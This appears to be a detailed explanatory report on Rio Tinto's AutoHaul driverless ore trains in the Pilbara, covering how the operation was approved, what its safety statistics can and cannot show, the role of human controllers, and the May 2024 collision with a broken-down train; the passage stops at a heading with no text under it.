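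Removing drivers also removes their mistakes. Train crews in Australia went past the limit of their authority 609 times in 2017–18, or 2.677 times per million train-km. At an assumed average of 60 km/h, that is once every 6,200 hours, far more often than any safety integrity level (SIL) allows for a dangerous failure. But most overruns do no harm, and Rio Tinto already had train protection to catch them before AutoHaul, so eliminating them adds little to AutoHaul's safety benefit.

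### Why distance run could not prove the case

Engineering News' *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul* (2018) reports that trains had covered more than three million km in autonomous mode by the time of the approval. Serious railway accidents are so rare that this distance provides very little evidence about their likelihood.

If collisions happen independently at an average rate of r per million km, the chance of having none in n million km is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn is about 3, so after n million km without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n per million km. Three million km without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one per million km.

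The national rate is much lower than that. In 2017–18, ONRSR counted six collisions on running lines (tracks used for through journeys, as opposed to yard tracks) in 227.5 million train-km, or 0.026 per million. Rio Tinto would have needed 100 million km without a collision to show a rate below 0.03, which is slightly above the national figure. Its mines ship about 330 million tonnes a year in trains carrying 28,000 tonnes, which is about 11,800 round trips. Even if every trip took the longest route, about 1,000 km there and back, covering that distance would take more than eight years.

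An ordinary railway would usually fail this test. With a true rate of exactly 0.026, it would have only a 7% chance of covering 100 million km without a collision. A single collision would raise the distance needed to pass to about 158 million km.

The national figure is not an ideal benchmark either, because only one of the six collisions involved a moving train running into a different train, and that was at low speed. Three involved track machines or road-rail vehicles travelling in convoy. In another, staff were dividing a train when one half rolled back two metres into the other. In the sixth, a crew van rolled away and hit a wagon. The table shows how much the choice of benchmark matters.

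| Australian benchmark, 2017–18 | Events | Rate per million km | Distance without an event needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train derailments | 44 | 0.500 | 6 million km |
| All running-line collisions | 6 | 0.026 | 114 million km |
| A moving train hitting another train | 1 | 0.004 | 680 million km |

The derailment rate uses freight train-km, and the others use all train-km. Six events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the statistical range is about 0.01 to 0.06 per million km. The count was similar in later years, with five collisions in 2022–23, or 0.02 per million, and another five in ONRSR's *Rail Safety Report 2023–2024*.

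Derailments were about 19 times as common as collisions, but even they were too rare for three million km to be convincing evidence of safety. A railway with the average freight derailment rate would have about a 22% chance of covering that distance without one. Ten loaded ore wagons derailed on the Tom Price line in February 2018, though ONRSR's list does not show whether the train was driving itself.

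A driver who could take over was also on board for nearly all of the distance, so it tested the software and the driver together. If drivers caught nine out of ten dangerous errors, an upper limit of one collision per million km with a driver would become ten per million km without one. Jackson reports a fully autonomous trial of 100 km in October 2017. By the same rule, that trial alone would show only that collisions happen less than once every 33 km. Developers of driverless road trucks face the same problem when they cite their test mileage.

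The rule also explains why suppliers calculate SIL 4 failure rates instead of measuring them. Proving the 3 × 10⁻⁹ in the earlier example would take a billion hours without a dangerous failure, or about 2,300 years for 50 trains. Doggett's list of what ONRSR considered includes level crossings, lookouts, staff training and collision detection, but no minimum distance.

### Hazards that nobody listed

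A safety argument built from a list of hazards covers only the hazards on that list. If the listed hazards would cause a collision once every 250 years, and hazards nobody thought of would cause one every 50 years, the actual rate is one every 42 years. Making the listed hazards four times less likely would improve that only to one every 48 years. A very low calculated rate therefore justifies confidence only if the list is nearly complete.

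Removing a driver makes the list harder to complete. Drivers do some things that aren't in any procedure, such as noticing an unfamiliar noise or being suspicious of water beside the track. Engineers can replace only the tasks they know about, so it is very important that they ask drivers what the job actually involves.

Hazards can also come from parts that each work as intended. In BHP's 2018 runaway, the electronic brakes released as designed, and train protection could not reapply them. A team checking each system against its own specification could easily miss that combination. Rare work, such as the rescue in May 2024, is another weak point because people then take over some of the work of keeping trains apart.

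Operators have reason to keep looking for hazards, because they are legally judged on what they ought to have known as well as what they knew. Running with a driver on board is one of the best ways to find them. Each time a driver takes over, either a control has failed or the team has found a new hazard to add to the list. The 3/n rule is more encouraging here: a problem that occurs at least once per million km has a 95% chance of appearing within three million km. Much rarer problems will probably first appear after the drivers have gone.

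## Obtaining approval in stages

ONRSR approved AutoHaul in stages. It first let Rio Tinto move an unoccupied train once, inside a yard. It then allowed a series of controlled journeys, and in May 2018 it approved driverless running on the network, with conditions. The fullest public accounts of the process are Doggett's presentation of October 2018 and ONRSR's *Annual Report 2017–2018*.

### What an approval means

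Under Western Australia's rail safety law, a company that ran trains without accreditation risked a fine of up to A$1.5 million. Rio Tinto already held accreditation for its trains with drivers. To run them without drivers, it needed a variation of that accreditation, which the law requires when an operator wants to change the "scope and nature" of its operations.

ONRSR accredits an operator that has shown the "competence and capacity" to manage the risks, but it does not certify that a train is safe. The operator must also show that it can carry out its safety management system (the written procedures and controls it uses to run the railway) and that it has the money or insurance to cover accidents it could foreseeably cause.

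The company must also have consulted its workers, their safety representatives and any union representing them about that system. It has to give them a reasonable chance to comment and then tell them the outcome. Unions could therefore comment, but they could not block the approval.

ONRSR must refuse an application unless the operator has demonstrated all this. It has six months to decide, or longer if it asks for more information or sets a later date in writing. It must give reasons for a refusal or for any condition it imposes, and the operator can ask for a review.

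The law also lets ONRSR accredit an operator for just one part of a railway or for particular activities, including tests, so ONRSR can authorise a trial without authorising the service the trial is meant to lead to.

### Four stages, three permissions

Doggett calls the plan an "accreditation strategy". Its four steps are the modes of the onboard equipment: passive, driver assist, attended and driverless. Each step makes one main change, so if a problem appears afterward, engineers have few possible causes to check.

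ONRSR asks for such a strategy from any major project that follows its guideline. In the current version (ONRSR, 2020), it expects a document that sets out which applications the project will make and when, and which company is in control at each phase. The guideline dates from 2014, and the 2020 revision made only minor edits to the main text, so Rio Tinto probably faced much the same expectations.

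The first approval to run trains automatically required a trained driver on board to monitor the safety systems, according to ONRSR's *Annual Report 2016–2017*. Rio Tinto then sought further variations as it developed new controls for the remaining risks.

In July 2017 ONRSR authorised a driverless train for a trial only. The trial may have been the yard movement or the journeys that followed it, but neither Doggett nor the annual report dates the yard movement.

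The first driverless journey on the main line covered nearly 100 km, from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo. Jackson reported that Rio Tinto announced it on 2 October 2017, so it took place that day or shortly before. Rio Tinto staff and ONRSR representatives monitored the train in real time, some from beside the track and others from Perth.

| Date | Step | On board |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Attended running begins | Driver |
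| July 2017 | ONRSR authorises a driverless trial | – |
| By 2 October 2017 | Nearly 100 km from Wombat Junction to Paraburdoo | Nobody |
| End of March 2018 | About 65% of train-km in automatic mode | Driver |
| May 2018 | ONRSR approves driverless running | – |
| 10 July 2018 | First ore delivery, 280 km from Tom Price to Cape Lambert | Nobody |
| December 2018 | Full deployment | Nobody |

Sources differ on two of these dates. Yusuf and colleagues say ONRSR granted the approval on 16 May, while Rio Tinto (2018) announced it on 18 May, the date most reports use. Yusuf and colleagues also put full deployment in December 2018, but Rio Tinto's *How did one of the world's largest robots end up here?* (2019) says the system became fully operational in June 2019. The official celebration was held that month, and most of the trains had been running without crews since at least February.

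Attended running had reached a 65% share before the approval. In October 2017 the share was about 50%, according to The Engineer's *Rio Tinto completes first fully autonomous rail journey in Western Australia*. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the earlier one covers only what the company called its "pooled fleet" and the later one covers all trains.

### What ONRSR examined

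ONRSR's rail safety officers and technical specialists examined equipment in the field, attended trials on site and visited the signalling software laboratory. In a laboratory, engineers can simulate faults, such as a late message or conflicting outputs from two computers, without putting a real train at risk. ONRSR describes its review of the risk controls and its contact with the independent safety assessor as "key to the assessment".

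The assessor mattered a great deal because the regulator, ONRSR, was small and could hardly have checked all of AutoHaul's software itself. In June 2017, ONRSR had 84 staff in its national office and 12 in Western Australia, where it oversaw 44 accredited operators.

Rio Tinto's principal engineer, Lido Costa, told a 2023 webinar that the company used independent experts in France, Italy, England and Australia to sign off the system's safety as part of ONRSR's process (National Rail Skills Hub, *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*).

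The project employs its own assessor, which is an obvious weakness. ONRSR's guideline partly addresses this by requiring open access between the assessor and the regulator, so that the company does not control what the regulator hears. The assessor must also rank the remedial actions by risk and end with an unambiguous opinion on safety and on any limits to how the operator may use the equipment.

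Costa called getting ONRSR's approval "one of the biggest challenges" of the project. Rio Tinto involved officials early and took them on test runs during development. The company said in TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous trains get regulator's go-ahead in Australia* (2018) that the officials made several trips to the Pilbara in the 18 months before approval.

Early contact lets a regulator raise problems while they are still cheap to fix. It can also make it harder for the regulator to refuse approval, because by the end it has spent years helping to shape the project. The internal debates Doggett describes suggest that ONRSR did not treat the final stage of approval as a formality.

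### The regulator's concerns

Doggett lists five matters that ONRSR considered before approving the move from attended to driverless trains. He does not explain how ONRSR settled each one, but other sources show why they mattered.

**Level crossings.** Besides the public crossings, Costa counted 61 passive ones, which are closed to the public and give farmers and utility companies access to land and equipment. Rio Tinto replaced the bumper gates there with new procedures and trained people to follow them. It also met regularly with landholders and companies such as Telstra and Western Power. Where a railway crosses a public road, the law requires the railway and the road's manager to assess the risks and seek a written agreement on who does what.

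ONRSR had to consider how track workers who relied on a lookout would get enough warning of a train that had no driver to sound the horn.

Costa said Rio Tinto produced more than 1,000 documents to qualify people to operate and maintain the new systems. It prepared the material in advance but taught it shortly before people needed it so that they would not forget it.

At first, the suppliers' engineers understood AutoHaul best. If they left without passing on that knowledge, Rio Tinto's staff could change part of the system during maintenance without realising that the safety argument depended on it. In its guideline, ONRSR therefore expects the company that will operate and maintain the equipment to help manage its risks at every phase of a project.

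Only one of the five matters, the impact detector, concerned a single piece of onboard equipment. The others depended at least partly on people and procedures, which cannot be tested in a software laboratory.

Doggett also lists five difficulties for the regulator, beginning with the lack of a precedent. ONRSR had no accident record from another long-distance driverless ore railway to study, and no conditions from an earlier approval to copy.

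Another difficulty was deciding how much technical detail the regulator should examine. A regulator that looks only at summaries may miss a serious fault, but if it examines every design decision, it starts to share responsibility for the design, a responsibility the law places on the operator and its suppliers. The other three difficulties were defining suitable safety standards, judging whether Rio Tinto had demonstrated its competence, and monitoring the railway afterwards.

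### Two different "three million kilometres"

Rio Tinto said in May 2018 that its trains had run more than three million km in automatic mode. The state's mines minister gave the same figure 13 months later, in June 2019, in the Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul*.

The first figure covers running since early 2017 with a driver on board, while the second appears to cover driverless running, which began in regular service in July 2018. The second figure was probably out of date. Five days later, Global Railway Review's *Successful rollout of AutoHaul™ is celebrated by Rio Tinto* (2019) reported that the trains had travelled more than 4.5 million km since their first deployment in 2018.

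| Announced | Distance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Over 3 million km | Automatic running with a driver, since early 2017 |
| December 2018 | Over 1 million km | Automatic running since the first loaded driverless trip in July 2018 |
| 14 June 2019 | Over 3 million km | "Autonomously", no start date given |
| 19 June 2019 | Over 4.5 million km | Automatic running since deployment in 2018 |

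The two June figures can be checked against the railway's traffic. Rio Tinto's *Finding better ways to provide the materials the world needs*, the source of the December figure, gives the average round trip as about 800 km. At roughly 11,800 round trips a year, all the ore trains together cover about 790,000 km a month.

Driverless trains would have had to cover about 640,000 km a month, or 81% of the total, to get from 1 million km at the end of December to 4.5 million by mid-June. Reaching only 3 million would have required about 360,000 km a month, or 46%. By February, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running without crews, so 4.5 million fits much better. At 640,000 km a month, the trains would have passed 3 million km around the beginning of April.

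The difference matters when people cite these distances as evidence. When ONRSR gave its approval, Rio Tinto had publicly reported one driverless journey, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. That journey covered about 1/30,000 of the distance that trains had run automatically.

### What the stages could and could not reveal

A year or more of attended running in ordinary traffic, with the equipment driving and a driver aboard to limit any damage, would expose needless stops, poor handling on particular hills and gaps in radio coverage. The same equipment drives the train in driverless operation, so most of what engineers learned about its driving still applied without a driver aboard.

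Rio Tinto and ONRSR do not appear to have published a record of when drivers took over during this stage, so outsiders cannot tell how often drivers had to intervene in the three million km of attended running.

The driverless trial tested only whether the railway could manage a train with nobody on it, and conditions were easier than in normal service. Rio Tinto calls the July 2018 delivery its first loaded driverless run, so the train on the earlier journey was presumably empty. By Doggett's figures, an empty train weighs about 7,500 tonnes, roughly a fifth of a loaded one. Loaded trains had run automatically many times by then, but always with a driver on board who could deal with a broken coupling or a brake fault.

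People on the ground and in Perth were also watching that one train closely. In normal service, control room staff divide their attention among about 50 trains. Workload problems, such as having to deal with several trains that stop at once during a radio fault, might not appear until many trains were running without crews.

Breakdowns are the hardest thing to test in stages because, as long as every train carries a driver, someone is already there when it stops. A response team can rehearse travelling to an empty train and recovering it, but gets little real experience until the drivers have gone. In its guideline, ONRSR asks projects to consider both normal and degraded operations when they study how people will use a system. This can identify some dangers in advance, but it cannot replace practice.

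Even a long distance without an accident also proves little about the rate of very rare ones. By the 3/n rule, three million km without one shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one per million km.

Rio Tinto reduced some of these risks by introducing driverless trains gradually after the approval. Between July and December 2018 it ran just over 1 million km without drivers, less than a quarter of the railway's normal traffic. This gave controllers and response teams time to learn, but ONRSR had already given its main approval. If the regulator had found a serious problem during those months, it would have had to restrict or suspend an approved operation instead of withholding the next approval.

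ONRSR had the legal powers to do so. It can inspect and audit a railway, order changes to the railway's safety management system, and add or alter conditions. It must normally give the operator 28 days to respond before changing a condition. If the change would be costly, it must also carry out a cost-benefit analysis and consult state ministers. If it sees an immediate and serious risk, it can suspend all or part of an accreditation at once.

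### What is public

ONRSR has published the stages of the approval, the kinds of checks it carried out and the headings of its main concerns. The safety case and the independent assessors' reports do not appear to be public.

Doggett says the full approval came with conditions, but he does not list them, and neither the annual report nor Rio Tinto's announcement describes them. The law required ONRSR's notice to Rio Tinto to state each condition and the reasons for it. ONRSR also keeps a public record of accreditations and statutory notices, the *National Rail Safety Register*, which is the obvious place to look for the terms of an approval.

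Parts of a safety case can reasonably be kept confidential, since it may contain suppliers' designs or details that would help someone interfere with the trains. But secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude from the approval. The published accounts show that ONRSR followed a careful process, but an outside engineer cannot use them to check whether the hazard list was complete, whether the assessors limited how Rio Tinto could use the equipment, or whether the conditions covered the recovery of a broken-down train.

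### Approving later changes

AutoHaul has kept changing since 2018. ONRSR's *Notifications of change versus variations of accreditation* sets out the two main routes for approving a change.

| Type of change | Examples | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the scope or nature of operations | A different grade of automation, a move from lineside to in-cab signals, battery-electric trains | Apply for a variation |
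| Listed change within the existing scope | A safety-critical part of a train, maintenance procedures, a new type of rolling stock | Notify ONRSR at least 28 days ahead |

For a variation, ONRSR assesses what the railway will be like after the change and whether the operator can manage the risks. It checks a notification less closely, mainly to see whether the change is within the scope of the accreditation and whether it creates an immediate safety risk. The operator should wait for a reply before going ahead, and ONRSR can object.

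Notifications are far more common than applications for variations. In 2017–18, ONRSR received 330 notifications and 52 applications for variations across all its operators.

Removing drivers was clearly a change of grade, so it needed a variation. Later changes are harder to classify. When Rio Tinto introduced driverless banking locomotives in 2020, ONRSR had already approved that grade of automation for the company's other trains. Whether Rio Tinto needed a new variation would have depended on how its notice of accreditation described the approved operation.

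A new version of the train protection software changes a safety-critical part of the locomotive, so the operator must notify ONRSR. An update to the driving software may not count as safety-critical, because train protection is not supposed to depend on it. A new command for train controllers might leave the locomotive's equipment unchanged but still alter how close one train can get to another. The operator makes the first judgement about which route applies, and a mistake can keep a change from getting the scrutiny it needs. Rio Tinto's handling of changes was examined after the collision of May 2024.

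A series of updates may also undermine an assumption in the original safety case, even if each update is harmless by itself and within the approved scope. The law requires operators to consider risks both individually and cumulatively, and to review their safety management systems regularly, by default at least once a year. ONRSR relies heavily on operators to do this well because it is notified of most changes separately.

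The law has changed too. ONRSR approved AutoHaul under Western Australia's copy of the national law, and amendments made elsewhere in Australia did not apply there until the state's parliament passed them. ONRSR's *RSNL* (2024) explains that many amendments were delayed or never enacted, which left the state with a "locked down" version from 2015. The full national law has applied in Western Australia since 1 October 2024, so Rio Tinto must now apply under that law if it wants to vary AutoHaul's approval.

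## The people who remain

AutoHaul took drivers off the main line, but train controllers and equipment specialists in Perth still decide where trains go, whether a stopped train may restart and how to recover one that has broken down. Drivers and maintainers in the Pilbara do the work that requires someone at the train.

### In the control room

A controller authorises trains and maintenance vehicles to move, and applies the rules that protect people working on the track. Controllers also monitor the communications and protection systems and allocate crews, according to an undated Rio Tinto job advertisement, WORK180's *Train Controllers*. Applicants need no experience because the company trains them. The usual way into the job in Western Australia is a traineeship of about 24 months, according to Jobs and Skills WA, the state's careers service.

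Train controllers everywhere spend most of a shift watching several screens that show where trains are and which routes they hold. Besides the level crossing cameras, Rio Tinto's controllers have live video from each locomotive, according to the Government of Western Australia. Hitachi Review reports that the controllers and the asset health evaluators share the monitoring of about 221 locomotives. The crossing equipment sends an immediate notification if road users got too little warning of a train, and Hughes also lists monitoring for crossings that stay active too long.

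Public accounts describe only a few of the commands that controllers can send. Controllers set routes and can release a train that has stopped after a suspected collision. Until May 2024 they could also send the on-site override, which let an attended train approach a disabled one. The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) says a supervisor had to check and approve that command first. Rio Tinto does not appear to have published a list of the commands that need a second person's approval.

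A second check prevents more errors when it is independent of the first. For example, if a controller selects the wrong train once in 1,000 commands, a supervisor who works out the right train separately might miss one error in ten, which would reduce the error rate to one in 10,000. A supervisor who approves by habit might miss nine in ten, which would reduce it only to about one in 1,100.

The supervisor has many other duties. When Rio Tinto advertised for one in early 2026, these included coaching, shift handovers, rosters, delays and safety events. The company described experience in rail or other safety-critical work as "desirable, but not essential".

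### How many trains each controller handles

Rio Tinto has not published the number of trains each controller oversees. The union refers to a "North Train Control" with its own radio channel, so the company evidently divides the network into areas. According to the 2026 advertisement, more than 40 trains run each day. Two controllers sharing 40 trains equally would have 20 each, and four would have ten each.

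Each desk needs four people, before allowing for leave and sickness. Controllers work three day shifts and three night shifts and then have six days off, so each person covers six of the 24 shifts in a 12-day cycle. Supervisors on the same roster work 12.5-hour shifts, which leaves half an hour for each handover.

The number of trains is a poor guide to a controller's workload. Ten trains running normally need little from a controller once their routes are set, but a single breakdown can require a response team, relief locomotives, protection for the people on the ground and new routes for the trains behind. The company therefore has to staff the control room for its worst hours, and an average would not show whether it does.

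### Watching, answering alarms and authorising exceptions

"Human oversight" can mean any of three jobs, which demand different things of people and go wrong in different ways.

| Job | Who does it on AutoHaul | What it demands | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching continuously | Drivers, during attended running | Steady attention while almost nothing happens | Attention drifts |
| Answering alarms | Controllers and asset health evaluators | Judging whether an alarm is real and what caused it | Frequent false alarms make people dismiss real ones |
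| Authorising exceptions | Controllers, supervisors and response teams | Knowing what a protection does before setting it aside | Someone sends a command to the wrong train or skips a step |

Driverless operation relies mainly on people to answer alarms and, when something breaks, to authorise exceptions. It relies very little on anyone watching continuously, despite the control room's many cameras.

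Rio Tinto uses laser scanners to monitor the level crossings on its AutoHaul network, and controllers use cameras to check what the scanners find. The company's trains make about 32 round trips a day, averaging 800 km each. If the network's 47 active crossings are spread evenly along its 1,700 km of track, a round trip passes about 22 of them. That makes some 700 passes a day, or one every two minutes, and a train at full speed takes nearly two minutes to clear a crossing. A person watching all the crossings would see about 350 passes in twelve hours, almost all uneventful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a screen on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

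When an alarm is serious, AutoHaul normally stops the train before a person investigates. A slow response then delays the train and reduces the amount of ore moved, but does not reduce safety. The dangerous mistake is to release a train that should have stayed stopped. False alarms make that mistake more likely, because someone who has released fifty trains safely may look less carefully at the next video. If the scanners raised one false alarm in every 1,000 passes, controllers would deal with about five a week, and real obstructions are probably much rarer.

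Exceptions are the most demanding of the three because a person sets aside a protection that would otherwise catch a mistake. They are rare, and usually come up when a train is blocking the line and there is pressure to move it.

### An open door on the Sydney Metro

Sydney's metro trains also run without drivers, and the response to a fault on one of them went wrong on 2 April 2025. Just after 8 am, a door on the crowded train developed a fault at Chatswood station. The control centre tried and failed to fix it remotely, then told two staff on board to close it by hand, according to the operator's account, reported by O'Sullivan (2025) in *Metro passengers left hanging on as door stays open on driverless train*.

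The train left with the door open. According to ONRSR's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025), it reached 99 km/h in the tunnel towards Crows Nest while the two staff stood at the doorway and kept passengers back. ONRSR says the train stopped in the tunnel so that the door could be closed by hand, but the operator said that staff stood by the door until the train stopped and that the door was closed at the next station.

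Sydney Metro's chief executive, Peter Regan, said that staff had overridden the door without fully following the procedure. He also said, in City Hub's *Sydney Metro Testing Begins in South-West as Door Incident Triggers Safety Review*, that the system had responded correctly and the control centre had applied the emergency brakes. This description of the response is generous, given that the train had already reached 99 km/h.

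A traction interlock normally prevents a train from pulling away with a door open. To run a train with a faulty door, staff isolate the door so that the interlock no longer checks it. This is safe only if they have closed and locked the door first. The control centre could not lock the door itself, so it depended on the actions and reports of the staff on the train.

ONRSR's enquiry covered the interlock, the door isolation procedure, staff training and safety-critical communication between staff. The operator tightened its rules on manual overrides, according to Railway Supply's *Sydney Metro safety faces scrutiny after open door incident*, and the state transport minister denied that pressure to keep to the timetable had contributed. The Rail, Tram and Bus Union wanted services halted until safety measures were in place, but the state premier refused.

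Two employees were beside the door throughout and may have prevented an injury. But the train could leave with the door open only because someone had overridden it by hand, so staff on board were not enough to make the exception safe.

### The crews who go to the train

In the Pilbara, most exceptions begin with a breakdown. The Mining and Energy Union describes a recovery on the night of 12 May 2024 in which a single broken coupling caused a lot of work.

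A loaded driverless train parted between its 18th and 19th wagons at 8.05 pm. Drivers travelled to it from two bases, and another driver set out from Cape Lambert with three relief locomotives. One of the drivers moved the front portion to a siding, where the Cape Lambert driver took over and drove it to the port. The relief locomotives then waited for permission to approach the 222 wagons still on the line. Shortly after midnight, the crew were preparing to couple up at the north end of those wagons when they heard a radio warning of a possible collision. A second driverless train ran into the south end minutes later.

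Even a driver on board could not have carried out the recovery alone. The union counted six workers at the site. Including the driver who had left for Cape Lambert, the recovery occupied at least seven people and three extra locomotives for more than four hours.

The crew must find the break in the dark, stop the loose wagons from rolling, guide a locomotive onto them at walking pace, reconnect the brakes and test them. Someone then has to drive a train that may be damaged or much shorter than usual down the same hills. Throughout, the people on the ground, the driver of the relief locomotives and the controller in Perth must agree on which train is about to move.

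### What happened to the drivers' jobs

Jackson reports from a single interview that Rio Tinto told its unions AutoHaul was meant to raise productivity, not to cut headcount, and that the company also expected to save money by employing fewer drivers. Costa, the principal engineer, told the National Rail Skills Hub in 2023 that "no-one" was supposed to lose their job. He said that the workforce was ageing, that some drivers left because the work was changing, and that the company concentrated on keeping enough drivers for shunting and recovery.

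These statements are compatible if Rio Tinto retrained some drivers and did not replace others when they left. The company does not appear to have published how many drivers it employed before and after automation. Its claim that nobody has lost a job to automation, which the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* repeated in 2025, is therefore about dismissals, not the total number of jobs. OECD's *How can automation contribute to energy efficiency and reduced environmental impact* (2018) put the reduction from driverless trucks at about 200 jobs at two mines.

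Rio Tinto took drivers, controllers and maintainers out of their normal jobs to form an "operational readiness team". They helped find faults in the system and then taught their colleagues. Costa thought workers would rather hear about the change from people who knew the job. In 2017 the company also pledged A$2 million for courses developed with the state government and South Metropolitan TAFE, a public training college. The partnership produced a national qualification in autonomous control and remote operations.

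The drivers who stayed spend less time on the road. Rio Tinto says driver changes used to involve 1.5 million km of road travel a year. The adviser Jackson interviewed called the reduction the project's biggest safety improvement. Australia has roughly 0.5 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-km. At that rate, 1.5 million km a year would lead to one death about every 130 years, or about every 26 years if remote roads are five times as dangerous. The benefit is modest, and response teams still have to drive out to stopped trains.

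### Skills that people seldom use

The Mining and Energy Union says its members have "embraced automation", but it also says AutoHaul has limited what controllers can see and made it harder for drivers to keep meeting competency standards. The union gives no figures or examples for either claim, and Rio Tinto does not appear to have responded publicly.

The first complaint arises because controllers no longer have a driver to ask, even though they have far more cameras than they did when every train had one. A controller could once radio the cab and find out what the driver had felt, heard or seen. Now the controller has only alarms and video until a response team arrives, and a forward-facing camera cannot show what has happened 100 wagons back.

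The second complaint is easier to support. Most of the driving that remains is slow work in yards and ports, which gives no practice in taking a 240-wagon train over a crest. According to Hitachi Rail, even the extra locomotives that push trains uphill now run automatically and can detach while the train is moving. If one trip in 100 ended with a driver bringing the train in by hand, there would be about 118 such drives a year, or about two each for 60 drivers.

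Bainbridge described this problem in general terms. Automation takes away the routine work that keeps up people's skills and leaves them the unusual cases that need the most skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

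If the finding from aviation also applies to trains, a response driver will probably remember how to brake but may be slower to diagnose a fault or work out where other trains are. Refresher training that covers only the controls would not address this. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper, makes the related criticism that the mining industry's own guidelines on autonomous equipment pay too little attention to how people and technology work together.

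The problem is likely to grow as staff retire. Many of the first response drivers had spent years driving on the main line before AutoHaul. S&P Global reported in 2024 that the industry expects a "rail cliff" as a large group of experienced staff leave. New drivers will have to learn in simulators or by driving some ordinary trains by hand, which would lose a little of the time that Rio Tinto automated the railway to save.

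## The collision of 13 May 2024

Early on 13 May 2024, a loaded AutoHaul train with nobody on board ran into the back of another ore train that had broken down about 80 km from Karratha. The collision badly damaged three locomotives. Nobody was hurt, though a recovery crew was working at the far end of the broken-down train. The Mining and Energy Union believes that controllers sent the driverless train a command called the on-site override, which Rio Tinto intended only for trains with a driver. ONRSR opened an investigation, but by December 2026 it did not appear to have published a finding.

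### From breakdown to impact

Most of the times come from the Mining and Energy Union, whose members were at the site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.05 pm, 12 May | A northbound driverless train of 240 loaded wagons parts between the 18th and 19th |
| Later that evening | Drivers take the front 18 wagons away, leaving 222 on the line, and three relief locomotives arrive |
| Around midnight | The crew start coupling the relief locomotives to the north end |
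| About 12.10 am, 13 May | A mayday call warns the crew of a possible collision |
| About 12.23 am | A second loaded driverless train hits the south end |

*Rio Tinto's Galah collision wrecks* (Pilbara Railways, 2024), an enthusiast's blog post, gives the same time for the impact. It places the collision near the 82 km mark on the line from Dampier to Tom Price, just north of the Galah crossovers, where trains can switch between the two parallel tracks. The blogger refers readers to the union, so the post may not independently confirm the time.

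The union blames AutoHaul for the breakdown too. It believes the software applied too much power as the train went over a crest, and says trains regularly separate there. That would explain why 222 wagons were standing on the line, but not why another train hit them. Train protection is supposed to keep other trains away from one that has broken down.

The stranded wagons stretched for about 2.2 km. When the mayday came over the radio, two of the six workers were on the train and the other four were within metres of it. The two on board got off. The crew thought the warning might be about the relief locomotives beside them, but the danger was more than 2 km away at the other end.

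The crew were at the safer end only because of where the coupling had broken. If the train had separated near its last few wagons, they would have been working close to the point of impact.

Rio Tinto said the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives. According to the union, the locomotives spilled thousands of litres of diesel into the Harding River catchment, which supplies drinking water to Karratha and nearby towns. According to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*, the state's Water Corporation saw no immediate threat to the reservoir because the weather was dry and the spill was some distance away. Rio Tinto reopened one track on 17 May and the other the next day.

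### The on-site override

In a recovery, relief locomotives must run right up to the disabled train, so controllers need a way to make an exception to train protection.

According to the union, Rio Tinto had recently introduced the on-site override after a collision at its Marandoo mine. The override was meant to prevent collisions while relief locomotives approached a disabled train. The union does not say when the Marandoo collision happened or how serious it was, and neither Rio Tinto nor ONRSR appears to have published an account of it.

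The override was only for attended trains. Once a supervisor had approved the command and it had reached the train, the driver had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on automatically. The driver then had to talk to the lead shunter, who directs the coupling from the ground, and stop short of the area where the crew were working.

The European Train Control System, which AutoHaul uses for train protection, has a similar mode called On Sight. It lets a train enter track that may be occupied, at low speed, with the driver responsible for looking ahead and stopping. Rio Tinto's "on-site" override may be a version of this mode, as the names sound almost the same. Both rely on the driver to keep watch in place of the protection that the controller has set aside.

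The union believes that controllers meant to send the override to the relief locomotives north of the stranded wagons, but sent it to the loaded train to the south. Nobody was on board that train to notice the mistake.

This part of the union's account is weaker than its description of the scene, because the crew knew where they were standing and when the mayday came but could not see what controllers in Perth were sending. The sequence is also unclear. The crew had already started coupling up when the mayday came, so the relief locomotives had presumably received permission to approach. If so, controllers may have sent two overrides, one to the right train and one to the wrong one.

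### Conflicting accounts

The first public statements disagreed about which train had hit which, and about whether anyone was nearby.

| Date | Source | What hit what | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Rio Tinto | An autonomous train hit stationary wagons | Nobody "within the vicinity" |
| By 14 May | ONRSR | A recovery train hit the train it was sent to recover | Not mentioned |
| 14 May | Union | An automated train hit a broken-down train | Five workers |
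| 17 May | Union | A second autonomous train hit the 222 wagons | Six workers |
| July 2024 | ONRSR | An autonomous train and a loaded standing "rake" (a set of coupled wagons) collided | Not mentioned |

*Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (MacNamara, 2024) included both of the earliest statements. In its statement, ONRSR cautiously described what had been "reported" to it and said its first enquiries would focus on the signalling and whether people had followed it. ONRSR's later description, in its *Annual Report 2023–2024*, agreed with the other two.

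The correction matters because the relief locomotives had a driver. In ONRSR's first version, a person could have caused the collision by misjudging the approach to a disabled train, as can happen on any railway. In the later version, a train with nobody on board entered occupied track, which train protection should have prevented. A week later, *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (Trains, 2024) still described a recovery train hitting the disabled one.

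The Mining and Energy Union counted five people in *Workers lucky to be alive after automated Rio Tinto iron ore* (2024) and six in a fuller account three days later. The second figure is probably more reliable, since the later account describes where the six people were.

Rio Tinto's statement that nobody was in the vicinity was misleading to the public, because the crew were working on the train that was hit and someone thought the danger serious enough to broadcast a mayday. The statement could be defended if it referred to the point of impact, about 2.2 km from the crew. The union also complained that calling 222 loaded wagons "a set of stationary wagons" understated the accident, and said that in the days afterwards Rio Tinto had not asked any of the six for a witness statement.

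### Rio Tinto's response

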